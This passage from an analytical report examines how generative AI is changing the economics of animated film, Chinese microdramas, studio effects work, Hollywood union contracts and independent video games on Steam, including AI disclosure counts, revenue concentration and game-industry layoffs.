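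The film probably cost more than the "$200" in some headlines. Variety India's *Niu Lai* (2026) traces that figure to reports of 1,000 to 1,600 yuan, which the makers haven't confirmed. A Reuters story in the Oman Observer, *Low-budget film sparks China box-office revolt*, puts the cost in the thousands of dollars. Neither figure is likely to include Xin's time. If he worked half-time for five years and could have earned 70,000 yuan a year elsewhere, his labour was worth 175,000 yuan, or about $26,000.

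*Niu Lai* opened in 245 cinemas without a trailer or any publicity, according to Creative Bloq. Only 236 people saw it in its first nine days (Gizmodo's *The Year’s Ugliest Animated Movie Has Become an Anti-AI Phenomenon*), fewer than one per cinema. After mocking clips spread online, it sold nearly 300,000 tickets in one day. By late October it had taken 64.29 million yuan, about 38 times what *Sanxingdui* took in its first 11 days.

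Some viewers called *Niu Lai* a form of resistance to polished AI pictures. Others had less serious motives, and one student told the Associated Press that he recommended it to friends as a prank. Liang Xia, an animation producer in Shanghai, told Reuters that such hits are "impossible to replicate deliberately". The film's success shows how unpredictable hits are, but it is weak evidence about whether audiences will pay more for films made without AI.

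### Low budgets without generative AI

*Flow*, a wordless animated film about a cat in a flood, is a better example of what a small team could do without generative AI. The Latvian director Gints Zilbalodis and a few dozen colleagues in Latvia, France and Belgium spent about five and a half years on it, using the free 3D program Blender. The film cost about €3.5 million and won the Oscar for best animated feature in 2025. Zilbalodis had made his previous feature, *Away*, alone.

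| | Images made with AI | Team | Time | Budget | Computing | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind* | All | 15 | About two weeks, after years of writing | Under $500,000 | $400,000 | Not reported |
| *Sanxingdui* | All | Nearly 100 | Over two years | Over $1.5 million | Not reported | $253,000 in 11 days |
| *Zombie Scavenger* (short) | All | 1 | 10 days | $440 | Not reported | Over 60 million free views |
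| *Niu Lai* | None | 2 | Five years | Disputed, but tiny | None for AI | Nearly $10 million |
| *Flow* | None | A few dozen | Five and a half years | About $3.7 million | None for AI | Over $35 million |

The two films that made money in cinemas took five years or more and used no generative AI. Five films are too few to show that AI puts audiences off, especially as anyone choosing examples of cheap films will pick the successful ones. The films do show that independents could make features before AI if they were willing to spend years on them. AI's clearest advantage here is that it saves time. Someone who needs two weeks or two years instead of five can try more ideas, and loses less time by abandoning a bad one.

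*Critterz*, an animated feature that OpenAI is supporting with its tools and computing, was supposed to show the same advantage. Its producers announced in September 2025 that a team of about 30 would make it in nine months for under $30 million, in time for Cannes in May 2026. They planned to hire actors for the voices and artists to draw sketches for the AI to work from. Even within that budget, the film could cost about eight times as much as *Flow*. Big-studio animation often costs $100 million or more, so the plan would do more to cut studios' costs than to help independents enter feature animation.

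### Microdramas

AI has spread much faster in Chinese microdramas, serials with episodes of a minute or two that people watch on their phones. China had about 660 million microdrama viewers at the end of 2024, according to an official survey of internet use. Ganglani reports that the business magazine *Caixin* found that AI generated over 95% of the more than 120,000 microdramas released in the first quarter of 2026, compared with almost none a year earlier.

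A microdrama made with AI can now cost as little as $3,000, or about $38 an episode for an 80-episode serial. Live-action serials have typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $50,000, 80 episodes would cost about $625 each. The format hides AI's weaknesses, because a small screen conceals faults and viewers rarely notice whether a shop sign is legible. It also suits melodramas about emperors and dragons, which are much cheaper to generate than to film.

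The 95% figure is a share of titles, so it can't show how many actors and crew members lost work. About 6,000 serials were still made without AI. If producers had released 6,000 live-action serials in the same quarter of 2025, AI would have added to the market without replacing anyone. If they had released 10,000, AI might have taken 40% of the live-action work. A count of shooting days at the big studio complexes would be more informative than the share of titles. An AI serial certainly needs no actors on set, make-up artists or drivers, and producers have much less reason to risk $50,000 when they can test a story for $3,000.

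The people who make AI serials may also earn little from them. The analytics firm DataEye estimated China's market for AI comic dramas, a closely related category, at 16.8 billion yuan in 2025, China Daily reported. If that revenue doubled in 2026 and producers kept releasing AI serials at the first quarter's rate, about 456,000 a year, average revenue would be about 74,000 yuan ($11,000) per serial.

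Producers of paid microdramas often spend most of their revenue on advertising to bring viewers to the first episodes. If advertising took 80% of revenue, the average serial would have about $2,200 left, less than the lowest reported production cost. A few hits could still make some producers rich, and the platform that sold the advertising would be paid whether or not a serial succeeded.

### How studios use the tools

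Studios have mostly used AI for particular shots rather than whole films. Netflix first used generative AI in final footage to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series released in April 2025. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with ordinary effects tools, and that the series couldn't have afforded the sequence otherwise.

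By that account, the saving paid for a more ambitious series and nobody lost a job. The biblical drama *House of David*, on Amazon's streaming service, followed the same pattern, with about 70 AI shots in its first season and several hundred in its second. But the argument applies only to shots that a production would otherwise have gone without. If effects artists become ten times faster at everything, their employers will need ten times as many shots to keep them all busy.

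Netflix committed itself further to AI in March 2026, when it bought InterPositive, an AI company founded by Ben Affleck, the film-maker whose scepticism Shapiro had disputed. Affleck's crime thriller *Animals* came out on Netflix on 9 October. He said he had used AI for "lots of things" in the film, but was a little hesitant to say which, because he thought films should keep up the illusion of reality.

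He may also have had a commercial reason. Loynds describes how viewers mocked the use of AI in *Animals* and, in 2023, in the opening credits of Marvel's *Secret Invasion*. Online mockery doesn't necessarily reduce viewing, but it gives studios a reason to keep quiet about AI. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether studios are using AI to make more shots or to hire smaller crews. Studios also have more reason to publicize a spectacular shot that AI made affordable than to disclose that they hired fewer people. The fall in American film jobs doesn't settle the question, because it has several other possible causes.

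Some directors prefer to combine AI with conventional film-making. Chuck Russell, who directed *The Mask*, runs a company that plans to put real actors in AI-generated settings. He told Screen Daily that "AI is a wild horse" and warned that it can run away with the story. The middle column of the hypothetical budget shows this approach, which saves $20 million while keeping the whole cast and more than half the spending on crew and shooting.

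### What the Hollywood contracts protect

Hollywood's main union rules on AI date from the agreements that ended the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023. Those rules were the starting point when both unions negotiated new contracts with the studios in 2026.

Under the 2023 writers' agreement, AI can't be a writer, and its text doesn't count as literary or source material. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft to rewrite must tell her that AI produced it, and can't use the draft to reduce her credit or pay. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. The agreement didn't settle whether studios may train AI on scripts they already own; the union only reserved the right to object.

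The actors' agreement distinguishes between digital replicas of real people and invented digital performers. A studio that wants a replica of an actor must get her consent and describe how it will use the replica. If the studio scans her during a production and has the replica perform scenes that would have taken her three days, it pays her for three days, so it can save money on sets and crew but not on her daily fee.

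Synthetic performers, who resemble nobody in particular, get much less attention. A studio has to notify the union and bargain over using them, but the agreement sets no minimum payment. *Crossed Wires* (Boykey Sidley, 2026) describes a 110-minute AI film with a cast of "lookalikes and imaginaries". Under the 2023 terms, a Hollywood studio would generally need a star's permission to use a lookalike, but could try to negotiate with the union over the rest of the cast. Actors whom audiences wouldn't recognise are most at risk, because a studio can replace them with synthetic performers.

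Crew members have more to lose than writers or leading actors, since crew and sets make up 44% of the hypothetical budget. IATSE, the union that represents most of them, agreed in 2024 that employers can't require members to write prompts in a way that displaces other members. The agreement doesn't stop a studio from planning a film that needs no sets.

None of these agreements binds a microdrama producer in China. Awards give some producers outside the agreements a reason to use human actors and writers. According to Creative Bloq, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences recently clarified that AI can't win Oscars for acting or writing, so a producer anywhere who hopes for one of those awards needs human actors or writers.

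### Finance, marketing and getting shown

AI helps most with finance, because a film that costs less needs fewer investors. Aitore Zholdaskali, another of *Hell Grind*'s directors, spent ten years getting his first conventional feature made. The producers of *Dreams of Violets*, an AI-generated feature that New York's Tribeca Festival accepted for June 2026, said in a Business Wire (2026) release that the film would never have existed without AI. But $500,000 is still far more than most people have saved, and a technology company paid for *Hell Grind*.

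Marketing is harder, and the film-makers who managed it best in 2026 had already built an audience on YouTube. Curry Barker's horror film *Obsession* had taken $371 million by the end of June (Chaudhry, 2026, *2026’s $371M Horror Sensation Is Now Available to Watch at Home*). Kane Parsons, who became known for his online *Backrooms* videos, also had a hit with a film based on them (Cobb, 2026, *Why YouTube Isn’t Afraid of Creators Leaving*). A fan campaign helped the cinema release of the animated web series *The Amazing Digital Circus* beat a *Star Wars* film (Fuster, 2026, *How 'The Amazing Digital Circus' Added to the Box Office's YouTube Bonanza*).

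None of these films was AI-generated. AI could help a filmmaker like Barker make a first film sooner, but it can't replace the years he spent gaining followers. Barker also relied on an intermediary. He made *Obsession* for about a million dollars or less, and the distributor Focus Features then bought it for around $15 million and released it in cinemas worldwide. Focus could wait until someone else had paid to make the film, just as publishers can when they sign novelists who have already self-published.

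Finally, somebody has to agree to show the film. *Sanxingdui* needed a permit from the China Film Administration, the first for a fully AI-generated feature, and an established company to get it onto thousands of screens. *Niu Lai* got into 245 cinemas with neither stars nor publicity, and its success annoyed some people who thought cinemas should never have shown it. Gizmodo reported that the state-owned *Beijing News* urged cinemas to "act as gatekeepers for the audience" and reject films that were plainly not good enough. If AI brings cinemas a thousand cheap features a year, they will have to turn most away because they don't have enough screens.

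## Video games: solo developers, studios and layoffs

Long before generative AI, individuals could make a game and sell it worldwide on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Steam has room for almost any game whose maker pays a $100 fee.

*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) traces this to two earlier changes. From about 2008, Steam and the console makers' online shops let small teams reach players without a publisher. From about 2013, game engines became cheap or free. An engine is reusable software that draws the scene, plays sounds and calculates what happens when objects collide. Asset stores also sold ready-made trees, monsters and footstep sounds, so a programmer who couldn't draw could still finish a game.

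| Game | Made by | Time | Copies sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stardew Valley* (2016) | Eric Barone, alone | About four and a half years | Over 41 million by December 2024 |
| *Balatro* (2024) | An anonymous Canadian, LocalThunk, with a freelance composer and a publisher | A little over two years | Over 5 million by January 2025 |
| *PEAK* (2025) | Developers from two small studios, Aggro Crab and Landfall | About four months | 15.7 million in 2025 |

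Barone finished *Stardew Valley* years before image generators existed, and LocalThunk has said that *Balatro* contains no AI art. *PEAK* came out when AI tools were common, but AI isn't needed to explain how quickly it was made. It is a small, cheap game about friends climbing a mountain together, and Alinea Analytics' *November's best-selling Steam games* (2025) describes such games as lean and quick to develop. Two developers repeated the feat in 2026 with the hide-and-seek game *Meccha Chameleon*, which they made in a few weeks, according to PCGamesN (2026).

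All of these are rare successes. They show that before AI, a tiny team could match a studio's sales, though not its volume of art, dialogue and animation.

### Where AI fits into making a game

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual industry event, published its latest survey in November 2026. Of more than 2,600 respondents, 40% used generative AI at work, up from 36% in the previous edition. GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year* lists the most common uses as research and brainstorming (73%), summarising data (62%) and writing or debugging code (56%). Only 8% used it for final art and other assets. These are presumably percentages of the respondents who use AI, since only 40% of all respondents use it at all. If so, about 22% of all respondents use AI for code and about 3% for finished assets.

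Coding suits AI partly because running a program gives quick feedback. If an agent's script for opening a door crashes the game, the agent can read the error message and try again. Rod Humble, a developer since 1990 who now runs the studio Megastructure, uses agents to write features, other agents to test them and an automated system to release the result. He told a conference audience that the software to coordinate all this was "the hardest thing I've ever done" and took six months to build (Feld (2026), in *Rod Humble and Luke Dicken size up AI's real impact*), long enough for a solo developer to finish a small game.

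Testing is harder to hand over to AI agents. They can check that a door opens every time, but they can't judge whether opening it is fun. In the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, agents could not playtest a real-time game. The consultant Tadhg Kelly described a team that let agents do so much of the playtesting that nobody was looking at the game.

Concept art, which shows the team how a place or character might look, never reaches the player, so faults in it matter less. A generated 3D model needs more work. It can't contain too many polygons, because the game has to redraw it perhaps sixty times a second, and its surface must bend properly at the elbows and knees. Someone also has to fit it with a digital skeleton before it can move. A video generator is little use for animation, because it produces a fixed clip of pixels, while a player may stop, turn or jump in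 the middle of a stride. Libraries of ready-made movements already gave small teams a cheap alternative.

Some successful games use AI voices. *Arc Raiders*, a shooter by the Swedish studio Embark, uses text-to-speech that Embark trained on the voices of consenting actors. The game sold millions of copies, although Eurogamer's reviewer gave it two stars out of five and objected strongly to the voices. American performers went on strike against games companies for almost a year from July 2024, largely over AI, and won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas.

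Part of a producer's coordination work has also become almost free. Madanamootoo co-founded a platform that turns a game idea into a production plan listing the tasks and the skills they need. Forty logged plans took about five minutes each and cost well under a dollar on average, while Madanamootoo and Alla estimate that a human producer would need one to two weeks and cost $2,400 to $4,800. One user called the tasks "good but generic". The comparison covers only writing the plan, and not a producer's later work, such as noticing eight months in that the team should cut a level.

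### Thirty thousand new games

By 4 December 2026, Steam had added 30,527 games that year, 44% more than in all of 2025, according to Indie Tooling's *Steam passed 30,000 new games this year. Most of them won't matter* (2026). Since 2024, Valve has required developers to disclose certain uses of generative AI on a game's store page. The table's first three columns of figures come from GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, and the last column is the difference between the first two.

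| Year | New games | With an AI disclosure | Share | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
| 2026, to the end of November | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |

Games with an AI disclosure account for 91% of the increase between 2025 and 2026. A separate count, GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, gives similar shares of games with disclosures, at 20% for 2025 and 41% for 2026. In November, 53% of 5,253 new Steam games had a disclosure (Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026)).

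The label is a poor measure of how much AI was used to make a game. It covers what players see or hear, so a single generated texture requires a disclosure, while a game coded entirely by an AI agent may not need one. Valve also rewrote the rules in January 2026, as Zimmer (2026) reported in *Steam Quietly Changed Its Generative AI Disclosure Requirements for Developers*. Some developers added labels to older games around then, so part of the rise in labeled games may reflect better disclosure.

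Few of the professionals in GDC's survey say they use AI for finished assets, yet nearly half of new Steam games carry an AI disclosure. Some professionals may be reluctant to admit using AI, but the gap also suggests that many of the extra games come from hobbyists and newcomers whom an industry survey doesn't reach.

Valve cancelled the February 2027 edition of Next Fest, where developers show demos, because the number of submissions had caused long delays in its reviews. At $100 each, 30,527 games bring in about $3 million in fees, which is tiny compared with the $19.86 billion that Alinea estimates Steam took in the first eleven months of the year. Valve's standard cut of those sales is 30%, with lower rates for bestsellers.

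### Who gets the money

Steam's revenue goes overwhelmingly to a few games. Nobody outside Valve has complete sales figures, so analysts estimate them, often from the number of reviews. WN Hub (2026) estimates that nearly 12,000 games released in the first half of 2026 earned over $1.9 billion in total, an average of about $160,000 each. The median game made $196, and only 145 games made more than $1 million.

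A study by the company Totally Human Media gives a higher median revenue for 2026 releases, $1,728. The median for 2016 releases was about $15,000, but those games have had ten years to sell, so the comparison overstates the fall if it uses lifetime revenue. Across the whole shop, the study found that the top 10% of games earned 98.81% of revenue (Game World Observer (2026)).

More new games seem to be sharing less revenue on Steam. Alinea Analytics estimates that Steam's total revenue rose 14.5% in the first half of 2026, to $11.1 billion. But Indie Tooling reports that the share of first-half revenue from games released that same year fell from 27% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. These figures imply that revenue from new releases fell by about 11%, from $2.6 billion to $2.3 billion. This looks like dilution, but AI games may not be the main cause. Alinea's *Steam is having another record year for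 revenue* (2026) points out that a new game has to compete with a decade of discounted classics.

Valve's own figures are more encouraging. According to The Daily Perspective's *Nearly 6,000 games earned $100K on Steam last year, Valve reveals* (2026), 5,863 games earned over $100,000 in 2025, up from just over 3,000 in 2020. About a quarter of the top new releases were their developers' first games on Steam. So more small teams can make a living than before, even though the typical new game earns almost nothing. Most of this growth came before the surge in AI disclosures.

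### Whether AI helps a solo developer earn more

Steam games that disclose AI use do worse on average. In *Three years of AI on Steam* (2026), the blogger fragwyz examined 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Among games released in the same month, those with an AI disclosure were about 55% as likely as others to get 100 reviews, which fragwyz takes to mean roughly 3,000 sales. That ratio had not improved in two years.

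Ross Burton of the analytics company Game Oracle reached a similar result in *AI in Games* (Burton, 2025), a study of nearly 10,000 games from 2025. Games that disclosed AI use averaged four reviews in their first month, while the rest averaged seven (Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*). A gap remained after Burton controlled for genre, release date, the developer's experience and publisher support. For established developers, the estimated loss of sales was 40% to 60%, according to Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals*.

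Neither study shows that AI caused the lower sales. A developer who can't afford an illustrator is more likely to generate the art, and probably can't afford a trailer either. The comparison groups also include games with AI-written code. Neither study isolates solo developers or counts the hours they worked, which matter a great deal for their income.

Suppose a solo developer needs two years to make a game without AI and has a 10% chance of selling 3,000 copies. She can expect one such success every 20 years. If AI cuts her chance to 5.5% but lets her finish a game in six months, she can expect one about every nine years. If each game still takes 18 months at that lower chance, she can expect one about every 27 years. AI makes her successes more frequent only if she finishes each game in less than about 13 months. At $10 a copy, 3,000 sales would leave her about $21,000 after Valve's cut,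 so even one success every nine years wouldn't be enough to live on.

Successful games also use AI differently. Fragwyz compared the disclosures of 138 successful AI games with those of 400 that had flopped:

| AI use mentioned | Successful games | Flops |
|---|---|---|
| Art, images or textures | 57% | 72% |
| Voices | 24% | 8% |
| Translation and adaptation for other countries | 18% | 6% |

Recording and translating thousands of lines is a problem for large games with budgets. *Arc Raiders*, *Crimson Desert* and *NBA 2K27*, among the best-known games with AI disclosures, all come from sizeable companies. The top two games with AI disclosures in each quarter often made around half or more of the revenue from all such games, so their growing share of Steam's sales is very weak evidence of what independents earn.

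### Players, prizes and *Clair Obscur*

Some of the gap in sales may come from the label itself. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, found that negative reviews criticised AI more often when a game disclosed it. But players don't reject such games outright. Madanamootoo and Alla sampled 86 games with disclosures and found that the median game had 85.9% positive reviews, a good score on Steam. Their comparison group scored 97.8%, but those games were unusually well liked.

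Disclosing AI use can upset players even when the finished game contains nothing made by AI. Many players were angry when Crystal Dynamics said it had used AI for early exploration and temporary content while developing a new *Tomb Raider* remake (Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* (2026)). Valve's current disclosure rule covers material that ships with a game, so Crystal Dynamics may have disclosed more than it had to.

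Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, thinks the labels "make no sense" because nearly all games will involve AI (*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026)). He isn't a neutral judge, since Epic owns a rival store and sells the Unreal engine. If he is right about future use, players will soon learn almost nothing from a yes-or-no label, and one that lists the AI-made parts would be more useful.

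The biggest dispute concerned *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a French role-playing game from 2025. It won nine prizes at The Game Awards that December, including Game of the Year. A week later the much smaller Indie Game Awards also named it Game of the Year and best debut, but withdrew both prizes within two days. The event's rules barred generative AI, and the developer, Sandfall Interactive, had stated that it used none but then confirmed that it had. Some AI-generated placeholder textures had stayed in the game at release by mistake, and the studio had replaced them within days.

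The organisers could easily justify withdrawing the prizes because Sandfall had broken a condition of entry, though it is less clear whether the condition was sensible. The few temporary textures barely affected how the game looked, and few players had noticed them. But if the rules allowed small amounts of AI, the jury would have to decide how much counts as small, and artists who objected to AI on principle would have no reason to trust the prize.

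*Clair Obscur* is also a misleading example of small-team production. Sandfall had a core team of roughly 30 but relied on freelance animators in South Korea, outside testers, actors, musicians and a publisher. The team could compete with studios of several hundred people mainly because of contractors and the Unreal engine rather than AI.

### The 2026 survey and the layoffs

GDC's *State of the Game Industry* (2026) reports that 34% of respondents had lost a job through layoffs in the previous two years, compared with 28% in the edition before. 林 (2026) reported in *遊戲開發者大會報告* that 21% of respondents were unemployed, up from 13%. Of those laid off, 54% still had no new job. They would make up about 18% of all respondents, so layoffs could account for most of the unemployment.

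The increase appeared between editions published less than a year apart, because GDC moved publication from January to November. GDC also had 12% more respondents and tried to reach more countries (Takahashi (2026), in *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*). Changes in who answered could explain some of the difference.

Large studios had more layoffs than independents:

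| Type of employer | Share reporting layoffs in the past year |
|---|---|
| Studios making big-budget ("AAA") games | 68% |
| Established independents | 35% |
| New independents | 14% |

Studio size alone could produce a gap like this. If every worker had the same 3% chance of being laid off, independently of colleagues, a five-person studio would have a 14% chance of at least one layoff and a hundred-person studio a 95% chance. A solo developer whose game fails isn't counted as a layoff. The figures therefore don't show that a job at an independent studio is safer. They are consistent with a few large companies cutting hundreds of people at once, as when Xbox announced 3,200 job cuts in July 2026.

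The survey can't show how many of these people lost their jobs because of AI. As in the surveys of other creative workers, respondents chose whether to answer and may not know why their employer cut their jobs. According to GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*, 63% of respondents lived in the United States. In the previous edition of the survey, only 6% of those affected by layoffs said their company had given AI as a reason. A company may describe cuts caused by AI as restructuring, or blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

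The layoffs have several other likely causes. Like other technology companies, studios hired heavily during the pandemic, before interest rates rose in 2022. Mergers and failed acquisitions also led to layoffs. The Swedish group Embracer, which had bought dozens of studios, laid off about 8,000 people in 2023 and 2024 after its finances collapsed. Players also spend much of their money on old games, which makes expensive new ones riskier.

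Simple replacement by AI doesn't fit the timing of the layoffs either, because they peaked in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to build a small game. Counts collected by Madanamootoo and Alla show about 8,500 layoffs worldwide in 2022, 10,500 in 2023, 15,650 in 2024 and 9,200 in 2025. Another 4,600 or so followed in the first half of 2026, roughly the same pace as in 2025.

AI use is also higher where layoffs are lower. Outside the United States, 44% of respondents used AI and 26% had been laid off. In the United States, the overall figures imply that about 38% used AI, and 39% had been laid off. This compares only two groups, and American workers cost more, which gives employers another reason to cut them first. Spending on AI could also lead to layoffs, even if AI does none of the work. Microsoft, which owns Xbox, is spending heavily on data centres and may look for savings elsewhere.

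### Junior jobs

A studio can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. At its peak, Turkey's games industry had more than 800 studios, mostly making mobile games, and many gave graduates their first jobs. Windows Central's *Xbox cut thousands of jobs*, summarising a report by the news site Rest of World, says this route into the industry no longer works as it should, largely because of AI. One developer had worked at a large studio that released a game a week. When he started his own company, he found that he needed only two employees with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

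His case supports both the claim about output and the one about production jobs, since one person gained a company and some beginners presumably missed out on jobs there. It doesn't show how many jobs Turkey lost to AI, because studios that release a game a week usually make very simple, ad-funded games, and that business had already weakened after Apple restricted ad tracking on iPhones in 2021. Better evidence would come from comparing job advertisements, by years of experience required, across studios that adopted AI at different times.

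European game unions think junior jobs are already clearly declining. *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, a manifesto that the British union IWGB Game Workers wrote with worker groups in Ireland, Spain and Italy, argues that employers use AI for tasks they once gave to juniors. It adds that many workers have no real choice about using AI, because some employers require it and others set targets that workers can't meet even with it. The remaining work is largely supervising the software and fixing its mistakes, which the unions consider duller and less educational. Checking the output properly takes up much of the time saved, but without those checks workers may get the blame for errors.

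The manifesto's argument about checking is strong and matches the experience of the visual effects company whose artists had to correct AI footage. But it doesn't establish how many junior jobs AI has removed, and its authors have an interest in resisting tools that employers buy to save labour. GDC's survey partly supports them. A small group of respondents said they had to use AI against their wishes, and several worried that their skills would decay. The share of respondents who thought AI was bad for the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 55%.

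Humble, by contrast, calls this the best time ever to be a game developer. He tells people to leave the code entirely to agents, but warns that AI left alone drifts towards the average, so developers have to push it towards stranger results. Luke Dicken, who used to lead AI work at the publisher Take-Two, is more cautious. He thinks that AI helps people avoid bad work, for instance by catching gaps in a design document, but that original ideas still come from humans. He also says studios are wasting money by chasing every new tool, and expects them to settle on a common set within three to five years.

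Humble can draw on more than thirty years' experience to recognise when an agent has built something dull. Madanamootoo and Alla report that students on their platform's programme can produce a professional-looking plan on their first day but can't yet reliably tell a good plan from a plausible one.
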